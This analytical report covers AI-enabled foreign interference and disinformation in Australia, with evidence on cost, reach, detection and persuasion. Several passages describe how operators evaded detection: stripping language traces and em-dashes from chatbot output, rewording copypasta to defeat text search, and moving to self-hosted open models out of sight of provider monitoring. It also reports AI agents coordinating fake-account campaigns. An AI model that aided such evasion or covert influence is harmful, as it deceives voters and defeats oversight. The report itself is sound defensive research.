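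The Russian case also makes it harder to be sure who is behind the clickbait pages. Judged by where its staff worked, the research centre would have seemed Latin American. Similarly, Facebook's records can show that a page's managers are in Vietnam, but not who, if anyone, is paying them. Profit is still the best explanation for pages that push readers towards advertisements, but the managers could be working for a customer in another country.

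### The 2025 federal election

Officials were worried about AI and foreign disinformation before the 2025 election. Nathan Smyth, a deputy secretary at Home Affairs, warned that disinformation was undermining democracies and that foreign actors were responsible for some of it (New England Times, 2025). The electoral commission ran a campaign on TikTok to reach young voters and tackle misinformation.

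The known foreign activity was fairly minor. Pravda Australia was the main foreign operation that researchers publicly linked to the election, and the commission's figures suggest that almost no voters saw it. This fits the electoral taskforce's fairly calm assessment before the vote.

Five days after the vote, Main (2025), who runs a communications intelligence agency, wrote for the University of Technology Sydney that Australia was "proving resilient to disinformation", although social media was making it more polarised. Main also thought it likely that politicians, their staff and voters had dealt with bots and fake accounts, mistaking them for real people. That is plausible, but no count supports it, and a bot may belong to an Australian party or a scammer as easily as to a foreign state.

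But Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney told Shvets and Scherer later that year that the level of misinformation in the election was a reason to look again at regulating it. Shen and Main may both be right, because misinformation from within Australia could have been a serious problem even if foreign operations were barely noticeable.

The quiet election in May 2025 is also only weak evidence against Wong's claim, because she made it 18 months later. The ABC and AAP investigations of AI-made Facebook content all date from 2026, when better tools for making images and video were available.

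### Has the government blamed anyone?

Australian agencies do not appear to have publicly blamed a foreign state for an influence operation that used AI. The closest case is one Mike Burgess described in November 2025, involving pro-Russian influencers linked to an offshore media organisation. He was almost certain that Russian intelligence directed the organisation, but called it only "likely" that Moscow instructed the influencers. He didn't name the organisation, and he is not reported to have said that the influencers used AI.

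The government has been willing to blame a state when it had the evidence, as with Iran over the arson attacks, but those attacks involved hired criminals rather than fake videos. It could also know of AI-assisted operations that it hasn't disclosed. The police seem to expect difficulty working out who is responsible for such operations. In the submission that Information Age reported in November, Ian McCartney of the AFP wrote that police and security agencies would need "stronger capabilities to identify, attribute, and respond to" malicious activity involving AI.

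### How the cases compare

| Case | Who exposed it | Use of AI | Who was behind it | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan deepfake network, 2026 | Australian researchers | Deepfakes of politicians | Links to an influencer business; apparently for profit | Hundreds of pages, audience unknown |
| Vietnamese-run news pages, 2026 | ABC, AAP, Agence France-Presse | AI images on some pages, unclear on others | Managers in Vietnam; apparently for profit | Almost 50,000 members in one group |
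| Inside Australia, 2026 | AAP | Videos of invented people | Operators in Sri Lanka; sponsor, if any, unknown | More than a million views for some videos |
| Pravda Australia, 2024–25 | Recorded Future, ABC | Automated copying; chatbots a suspected target | Pro-Russian network; exact control unclear | Up to 155 stories a day, very few readers |
| Pro-Russian influencers, 2025 | ASIO | None reported | Links to a group "almost certainly" directed by Russian intelligence | Unknown |

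There is good evidence that several of the commercial pages used AI, but only the two Russian cases plausibly involve a state, and an Australian agency's judgement supports that link in only one of them. The reach figures don't measure whether anyone changed their opinion or vote. NewsGuard came closest to measuring an effect, but it tested chatbots and couldn't separate Pravda's influence from that of everything else online.

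The Australian evidence for Wong's warning is therefore mostly indirect. Small overseas businesses with no apparent interest in who governs Australia have used AI to show invented Australians to very large audiences. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same, and the Singapore campaigns suggest what that might look like.

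## How does AI make interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise?

AI makes interference faster and cheaper mainly by doing work that people used to do, such as writing posts, translating them and sifting through information about possible targets. It helps much less with winning an audience, which many covert campaigns fail to do. AI text is also harder to recognise as foreign than the clumsy or copied text of older campaigns. But operators who use a commercial chatbot leave records that the company behind it can search.

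### What AI changes and what it leaves costly

Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. This took 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items a week per person, so either writing was only part of the job or the count leaves out many short comments.

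An influence operation has roughly six stages, and AI helps with some far more than others.

| Stage | What AI changes | What stays costly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Software sorts through far more information about people | Getting the information and judging what matters |
| Writing | Drafts take seconds | Checking the drafts |
| Translating | Fluent text in many languages | Knowing local politics and slang |
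| Creating personas | Instant names, faces and life stories | Accounts with a history that platforms don't remove |
| Distributing | Some posting becomes automatic | Followers, advertising and access to real media |
| Replying | Tailored answers at any hour | Earning the trust of real people |

The saving in the first stage can be very large. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarised findings by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, on how governments used its models. In China, intelligence work on religious affairs had gone from "many teams of analysts" to a single office, where an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile operators' data.

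Those cases involved surveillance rather than propaganda, but they matter for Wong's claim because a regime has to find its critics abroad before it can frighten them. AI could make this older, more personal kind of interference cheaper too, although people still have to carry out the intimidation itself, such as late-night phone calls.

Bad translation used to give campaigns away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write English comments, but not to write the website they promoted. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of that from the comments. The website, which was for a supposed research institute in Israel, had an article that mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called that government the traffic-light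 coalition.

The evidence on fake personas is more mixed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign whose operators posed as students, mothers, clerks and investors living in America. A chatbot can invent such a persona in seconds, but a work report that the operators uploaded to ChatGPT was largely about slower tasks, such as building up believable accounts with posts about daily life and preparing backups in case Facebook removed them.

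AI helps least with distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven posts from one prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The posts were worded differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but follower numbers are a much likelier explanation for such a wide gap than writing quality.

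### What happened when a propaganda site adopted AI

The best field evidence on speed comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories word for word from a few other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used AI to rewrite stories. The researchers could date the switch because one of that day's articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

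The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched to AI. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier part of the earlier period to avoid exaggerating the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money.

Copying an article already takes almost no effort, so AI probably increased the site's output by giving it more stories to work with. Before the switch to AI, the site depended on outlets that already had the slant it wanted. With AI, it could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and rewrite it to be cynical about the American government. Other leaked notes show that AI also scored stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

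The articles also became more focused on guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly a text concerned each topic, the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October for guns, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained sizeable after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Wack and colleagues also reported that a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The figure is an average of scores for each article, so it mainly shows that individual articles mixed more subjects. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole had broadened.

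The extra volume did not noticeably reduce quality. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch and found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

DC Weekly therefore supports "faster" quite well. It is weaker evidence for "cheaper", because the researchers didn't know what the site cost to run.

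### How much money does AI save?

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) worked out when a propagandist would save money by using AI. The paper dates from the first months of GPT-4, so its prices are out of date, but its reasoning still applies.

Suppose a human-written post costs w, generating a post with AI costs g, and paying someone to check it costs r. If a share p of the AI posts is good enough to use, the operator has to generate and check 1/p posts on average to get a usable one (two posts if half are usable). Each usable AI post therefore costs (g + r)/p, which is cheaper than a human-written post when p is greater than (g + r)/w.

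In an invented example, a human-written post costs $2, while an AI post costs a tenth of a cent to generate and 33 cents for a person to check. AI becomes cheaper once about 17 per cent of its posts are usable. If half are usable, each usable post costs about 66 cents, two-thirds less than a human-written one. If all are usable, each costs about 33 cents. Free AI would hardly change these figures, because nearly all the money pays for checking.

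"Faster" and "cheaper" largely go together. If checking a post costs a sixth as much as writing one, it presumably takes about a sixth of the time. Someone who writes ten posts an hour could check 60, and would have 30 to publish if half were usable.

Musser estimated the real figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda companies. The companies paid staff between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour to write between 5 and 25 posts an hour, which gave an average cost of 44 cents a post. It was harder to estimate how much faster people check posts than write them. Musser assumed two to ten times faster, based on studies of programmers using AI to write code, a fairly distant comparison.

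Using 10,000 random combinations of these figures, Musser found that AI began to save money, on average, once about 25 per cent of its posts were usable. The break-even point was between 12 and 51 per cent in most cases. If 75 per cent of the posts were usable, AI would save a campaign of 10 million posts about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Musser estimates that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded ten million posts in the data that Twitter released on covert state campaigns between 2018 and 2021. The data had large gaps, so the true totals were probably higher, but most countries would have saved much less than $3 million. That isn't much money for a government, but the saving may matter more to small contractors and to states that couldn't previously afford a large campaign.

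The bigger limitation is that Musser's model covers only writing. If writing is a fifth of a campaign's budget, making it free saves at most a fifth of the total. On a budget of $1 million, the two-thirds saving in the invented example would be about $133,000. Musser acknowledged that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

Some campaigns also spend heavily offline. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. OpenAI reported that the most ambitious of Rybar's plans had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. AI could have helped with the posts, but not with hiring agents or getting people to attend events.

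An operator may also keep its budget the same and use the saving to produce more propaganda, so the public sees more of it. DC Weekly seems to have done this, since it more than doubled its output.

### AI agents that run the accounts

Most of the remaining cost of writing posts is paying a person to check them, so the next big saving would come from removing that check. In the invented example, each post would then cost only a tenth of a cent, but the operator would publish the bad posts along with the good ones. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would keep a human checker unless they only wanted to flood a conversation, where quality hardly matters. Models have improved so much since then that removing the check is presumably much less risky.

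*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The researchers argue that one person could run thousands of such personas, which could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that did best.

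That would change the replying stage most. In 2016 a Russian employee could hold only a limited number of conversations in a shift, whereas agents could spend months in an online community, answering people individually and gradually becoming familiar to them. Schroeder and colleagues think the resulting harms are possible but not certain, and would depend partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting.

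*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how AI agents might coordinate, using a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to propose and rank tactics.

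The campaigners in the second version knew who their teammates were but held no meetings. They still boosted each other's posts and converged on the same messages nearly as much as those that did meet, and no human told them to. This is decent evidence that AI agents can organise themselves, but not that they could fool or persuade people, because the "ordinary users" were AI agents too.

Few known operations clearly count as swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, distinguishes swarms from automated botnets, coordinated fake personas and human-led campaigns that use AI. The Russian and Chinese operations that OpenAI has described mostly belong in the last group, because people wrote the prompts and decided what to do.

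Anthropic reported a closer case, in which a business used Claude to coordinate more than 100 fake social media accounts that pushed political messages for paying clients. Anthropic detected and banned the business. The case shows that AI can do some of the coordinating as well as the writing, and that a government could hire such a service rather than build its own.

### Can people or software spot it?

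Foreign propaganda often contained odd phrases or appeared in identical form on many accounts, which gave readers some help in spotting it. AI removes much of that help. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. The DC Weekly survey suggests the same, although it asked readers whether the site was credible, not whether they thought it was foreign or AI-made.

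AI text has its own giveaways, but operators learn about them. One operator who wrote articles for African news sites told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, the long dashes that many people associate with chatbots. OpenAI found that someone had deleted the dashes from one article on a Ghanaian site without replacing them, which left garbled sentences.

The odd mouth movements and garbled text that gave away the deepfaked protesters are also faults in particular tools, and better tools won't have them. Fact-checkers can often avoid this problem by checking whether the event happened instead of examining the image, as AAP did with the invented Senate Estimates exchange. That method doesn't work for a video of an invented woman giving her opinion, since there is no event to check.

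AI-detection software is less useful than its scores might suggest. Analysts at Recorded Future, the firm that spotted Pravda Australia, connected a website called Election Watch to a Russian campaign. The cyber security news site CyberScoop reported that Election Watch's articles scored high on AI-detection tools, but the analysts still couldn't be sure that AI had written them.

When most comments are genuine, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine comments than fake ones. Suppose a foreign campaign wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 comments on an Australian news page. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the rest, would flag 900 comments from the campaign and 1,980 from everyone else. More than two-thirds of the flagged comments would have nothing to do with the campaign. Even a detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would flag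 comments from the many ordinary people who use chatbots to tidy up their writing.

Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "copypasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly. A simple text search easily finds identical messages, but AI can reword the message for each account so that the claim is still repeated and the search misses it. Searches for sentences from DC Weekly's AI-written articles also found no matches, although Wack and colleagues could still trace many of the articles to a source through shared facts, quotations and images.

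Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade older detectors by also varying their posting times and slang. But Orlando and colleagues' simulation suggests this may be harder than it sounds. The better their agents coordinated, the more similar their posts became and the more often they shared the same material, and investigators look for both patterns. Perhaps operators could instruct agents to avoid this, but the agents might then work together less effectively.

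Clumsy campaigns still get caught. In one of the Chinese operations from June 2026, the suspicious X accounts had all appeared in late 2025, had few or no followers and quoted the same post within hours of each other. OpenAI noted that X seems to have suspended all of them without needing OpenAI's evidence. By their own count, the operators of an earlier Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days.

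### Who is behind it?

Knowing that AI wrote a post doesn't reveal who was behind it. The old language mistakes were useful because they hinted both that a post was fake and which country it came from. "Svetofor" suggests a Slavic speaker, but a post in fluent English could come from anywhere.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's electronic spy agency, counted 102 reported cases of generative AI being used to interfere with or influence an election in 2023 or 2024 (*Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, 2025). The cases affected 41 elections, or 27 per cent of those held. The centre couldn't attribute most of the campaigns to a specific actor. It had found only one case between 2021 and 2023, but part of the increase may be because people looked harder after ChatGPT came out.

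A state can benefit from uncertainty about who is responsible for interference. Western governments quickly imposed sanctions on RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, after the invasion of Ukraine, but campaigns of AI videos give them no such obvious target. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, said in its *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) that the videos allow "plausible deniability". States have long used front companies and hired proxies to hide their involvement, but AI makes it cheaper to produce a campaign with no official outlet behind it.

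### The traces AI leaves

Using AI can also expose an operation. OpenAI found the supposed institute in Israel while investigating AI-written social media posts, which led it to the institute's website and a dozen Telegram channels. In a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts, 34 were copies of other people's work. A reader of the website might eventually have discovered the copying, but wouldn't have seen users in Russia asking for promotional posts.

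Operators reveal a lot about their campaigns when they use chatbots for office work. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and the impersonation of American officials.

Even these records don't always show who is responsible. In one of the June 2026 cases, OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In the other, the prompts resembled the language of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't identify the users' institution.

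An AI company can observe an operation more easily than it can stop one. The same law-enforcement user had asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign had little success, and none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. A Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 came back and also used other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

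In Musser's model, each time an AI company bans an account, the operator loses perhaps half an hour to two hours of a worker's time setting up another. If operators had no other AI to use, and 75 per cent of the AI's posts were usable, the company would need about a 4 per cent chance of detecting misuse in each post before human writers became cheaper. But anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no company sees the prompts. When such a model is nearly as good, even modest monitoring encourages operators to switch to it.

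Some foreign interference operations already run AI models on their own computers. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes CopyCop, a Russian network that fills more than 300 fake news sites using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 models. Its leader is John Dougan, the propagandist who boasted in Moscow about training AI models. The Chinese "cyber special operations" also used models on local computers, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

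Other operators keep using American chatbots even though Chinese models are freely available. The June 2026 campaigns used them while criticising American AI, and OpenAI couldn't say why. Convenience may be part of the reason, as Musser suspected that many propagandists would choose the tool that was easiest to adopt, even if another would save them money.

Companies can report only what they catch, so their published cases probably make covert operators look more careless than they are. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works. An intelligence service that ran its own model, and kept its status reports out of ChatGPT, would leave no records with an AI company. Investigators would have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as when the accounts appeared, who paid for the websites and what informants told them.

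## Does cheaper interference change what people think or how they vote?

Cheaper interference doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. It lets a foreign state produce more propaganda, but people still have to see it and believe it. AI is very persuasive in experiments where people talk with it, but it barely changed people's opinions in the closest test of covert persuasion. Interference can also do harm without persuading anybody, for example by frightening a foreign government's critics into silence.

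### From output to votes

Arguments about AI and interference often confuse output (how much material a campaign produces), reach (how many of the intended people see it), persuasion (how far those people change their views) and electoral effect (whether the changed views alter who wins). Lower costs guarantee only that a campaign can produce more material for the same money. Pravda Australia published plenty of material, but almost none of its intended audience saw it. The fake protesters on the Inside Australia page did reach people, but had no known effect on anyone's vote.

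Suppose a campaign's posts reach 200,000 Australian voters and change the votes of one in 200 of them. That is 1,000 votes, or an average of fewer than seven in each of 150 seats. If AI lets the campaign write ten times as many posts, but the same 200,000 people see them, the number of changed votes may hardly rise.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considered both whether a voter receives a message and whether the voter accepts it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving of between a quarter and a half is useful but modest, given that the writing itself costs almost nothing.

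### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI persuades people. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

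Compared with the control group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
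| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' pace and length, it only matched the coached debating champions. An operator who wants a fake Australian to pass as human would need similar limits, because people can't type 300 words in a second. But one operator could still run many of these slower AIs at once.

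Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. A propagandist therefore loses little persuasive power by making claims up.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

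Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. A foreign campaign that wanted votes would have to hold its conversations shortly before polling day or repeat them, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

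Other experiments have tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. The American figures were smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. That shift is notable because most Americans already had firm views of Trump, but it measures what people told researchers rather than how they voted.

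### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

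The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error on the first figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen it partly because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and they paid participants to have ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never saw the message.

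The covert chatbot's effect was small partly because not everyone got its message. But even among people who did, the estimated effect was only about twice as large, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark probably isn't very persuasive. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open one.

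Even with this restrained approach, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A chatbot that pushed harder might persuade more people, but more people would also stop using it.

The gap between 1 and 21 points probably exaggerates the difference in lasting effect. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey, and the British follow-up suggests that most of the 21 points would have faded within a year. Covert persuasion also looked stronger among people who had an opportunity for it within a day of that survey, though its effect was still less than a third of the open conversation's.

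The covert result is more relevant to foreign interference, whose source or purpose has to stay hidden. A covert operation can't pay thousands of Australians to listen to its arguments. It has to wait for an opening, avoid suspicion and compete for people's attention, much as the covert chatbot did. The trial most resembles the Pravda network's suspected aim of slanting what ordinary chatbots tell their users. But the network's operators have less control, because they can't give a chatbot instructions and can only hope it repeats Pravda articles.

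Both studies tested private conversations rather than a foreign campaign on social media, which could include deepfakes, crowds of fake accounts repeating a claim, and real people arguing back. Most propaganda comes as posts and videos. Simon describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single written messages. A written message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but the researchers had paid participants to read it, and someone scrolling past the same message on Facebook may not.

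The American trial could overstate or understate how much a chatbot would sway Australians. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have fixed views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election or on a more divisive issue. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company might get larger effects by training a model specifically to persuade.

### The sceptics' case

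Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were free and plentiful before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. More false stories from AI would make little difference to that group, which already has as many as it wants. Everyone else has limited attention and gives most of it to a few mainstream outlets.

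They similarly argued that making fakes somewhat more appealing would hardly change what people consume overall, because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation. The appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance, and AI can improve reliable news too.

*Don't panic yet*, a later paper by Simon and Altay, adds evidence from real campaigns. In one experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found a minimal effect. Years before the chatbot trial, Kalla co-wrote a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact in American general elections at zero. Simon and Altay also argue that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than many had predicted, and less than older problems such as lying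 by politicians.

Parts of the sceptical case have weakened since 2023. The sceptics then set aside chatbots that befriend people before misleading them as "entirely speculative", but AI agents can now hold long conversations with little supervision. They also doubted that AI would make misinformation much more persuasive. That doubt is harder to maintain now that AI has beaten debating champions. Simon accepts that AI can persuade, and now puts more weight on whether it can get people's attention, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part.

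Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use such a powerful technology, its effects should be visible by now. That argument is reasonable for ordinary campaigning but weaker for foreign interference, because the most successful covert operations may be ones nobody has noticed.

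The demand argument only partly fits Australia's clickbait pages. Demand may explain why they ran angry stories about immigration, which many people evidently wanted to read. But it may do less to limit the size of the audience, because Facebook can show such posts to people who never searched for them, and a video with a million views has probably reached more than a small group of devoted partisans.

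The sceptics also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Australia is one, but their argument may apply less well to Australians who get their news in languages few local newsrooms publish in.

### Close seats and compulsory votes

Even a small effect can decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025 the Sydney seat of Bradfield was decided by 26 votes after a recount, so the result would have been reversed if 14 of the winner's voters had switched sides. A campaign that changed the vote of one in every 100 people it reached would have needed to reach only 1,400 of those voters.

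But an operator would have had to guess beforehand that Bradfield would be so close, find voters who lived there and move them all in the same direction. Given the field experiments, one in 100 is a generous assumption for a choice between candidates. Labor won 94 of the 150 seats, so Bradfield made no difference to who governed. A similar campaign would matter more if the parliament were evenly divided.

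Deepfakes that discourage people from voting would probably achieve less in Australia than where voting is voluntary, because Australians have a legal duty to vote and about nine in ten do. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) describes one such deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw and announce that the election was off. Connolly still won, but Vijay Rangarajan, who runs Britain's Electoral Commission, thought a similar fake in Britain would move "a significant amount of votes".

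Compulsory voting also brings people with little interest in politics to the polls. They may be easier to persuade than committed partisans, but they are less likely to read political material.

Preferential voting offers some protection too. Voters for the House of Representatives number all the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, and they repeat this until someone wins. A foreign campaign might persuade a Labor supporter to put One Nation first and Labor second. If One Nation is eliminated, the vote returns to Labor at full value, whereas under Britain's system, where voters mark only one candidate, Labor would have lost it.

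To change who wins a House of Representatives seat, a propaganda campaign must change which two candidates remain at the end of the preference count or how voters rank those two. Preferential voting therefore gives less protection where the party that benefits from the propaganda is strong enough to reach the final two. Protection is also weaker in the Senate, because parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support and a small shift in votes can decide the last seat in a state.

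Interference could also mislead people about how to fill in their ballots. A House ballot with several blank squares usually doesn't count, so a fake official who told people to mark only one candidate could invalidate their votes without changing their opinions. Jeff Pope, the electoral commissioner, gave a parliamentary committee a similar example in October 2026, according to The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026). He imagined a deepfake of a senior government figure claiming that ballots would count only if people filled them in a particular way.

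Many Australians also vote before election day. Andrew Ray told an earlier Senate inquiry that a deepfake released during early voting would be extremely hard to answer before anyone voted, according to Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*. Early voting also helps, because a fake that appears on the final night can't change votes already cast.

### Interference aimed at a few people

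Some foreign influence operations need to reach only one person, such as a ministerial adviser. AI may help more with finding the right target than with tailoring the argument, because personalised messages did little better than ordinary ones in the large British study Simon describes.

Sandra Booth, an acting deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told the parliamentary inquiry into AI that radicalising or manipulating someone online used to take months or years but now sometimes takes days. She attributed this partly to AI, and also to young people's grievances, their search for belonging and the sophistication of the networks that recruit them, according to Xinhua's *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026). The evidence shows that individuals can be vulnerable even if mass persuasion is weak. But it was mainly about young people and criminals, so it doesn't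 show that foreign states are using the same methods.

Intimidation is a stronger reply to the sceptics, because it hardly depends on demand. The target doesn't have to look for a threatening message, and may be frightened even if the threat is a bluff. If a regime uses AI to send hundreds of abusive messages to a protester in Melbourne, it succeeds when he stops going to protests, even though a survey of his political views would show no change.

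The Department of Home Affairs told the Senate inquiry that foreign governments could use AI to target journalists or dissidents, incite protests and worsen cultural divisions. These were predictions, and the Parliament of Australia gives no count of people affected. Counting them would be hard because, as Burgess has said, victims are often too frightened to report what happens to them.

### Doubt about what is real

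Even a fake that persuades few people may make others doubt genuine material. The ABC warned the Senate inquiry about a "liar's dividend", in which wrongdoers dismiss true accusations as fake news. Researchers at the Australian National University feared that constant uncertainty would leave some voters apathetic and distrustful. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also considers a steady loss of trust in institutions a more realistic danger than changed election results.

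Most of the Australian evidence is expert warnings rather than measurements of trust before and after people see deepfakes. In the clearest local example, Pauline Hanson and Peta Credlin had to answer questions from the public about fakes of themselves, which shows confusion but not a general loss of trust.

International research makes the worry plausible. *Don't panic yet* cites an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That scepticism makes propaganda less persuasive, but a state trying to spread doubt would be encouraging a tendency people already have.

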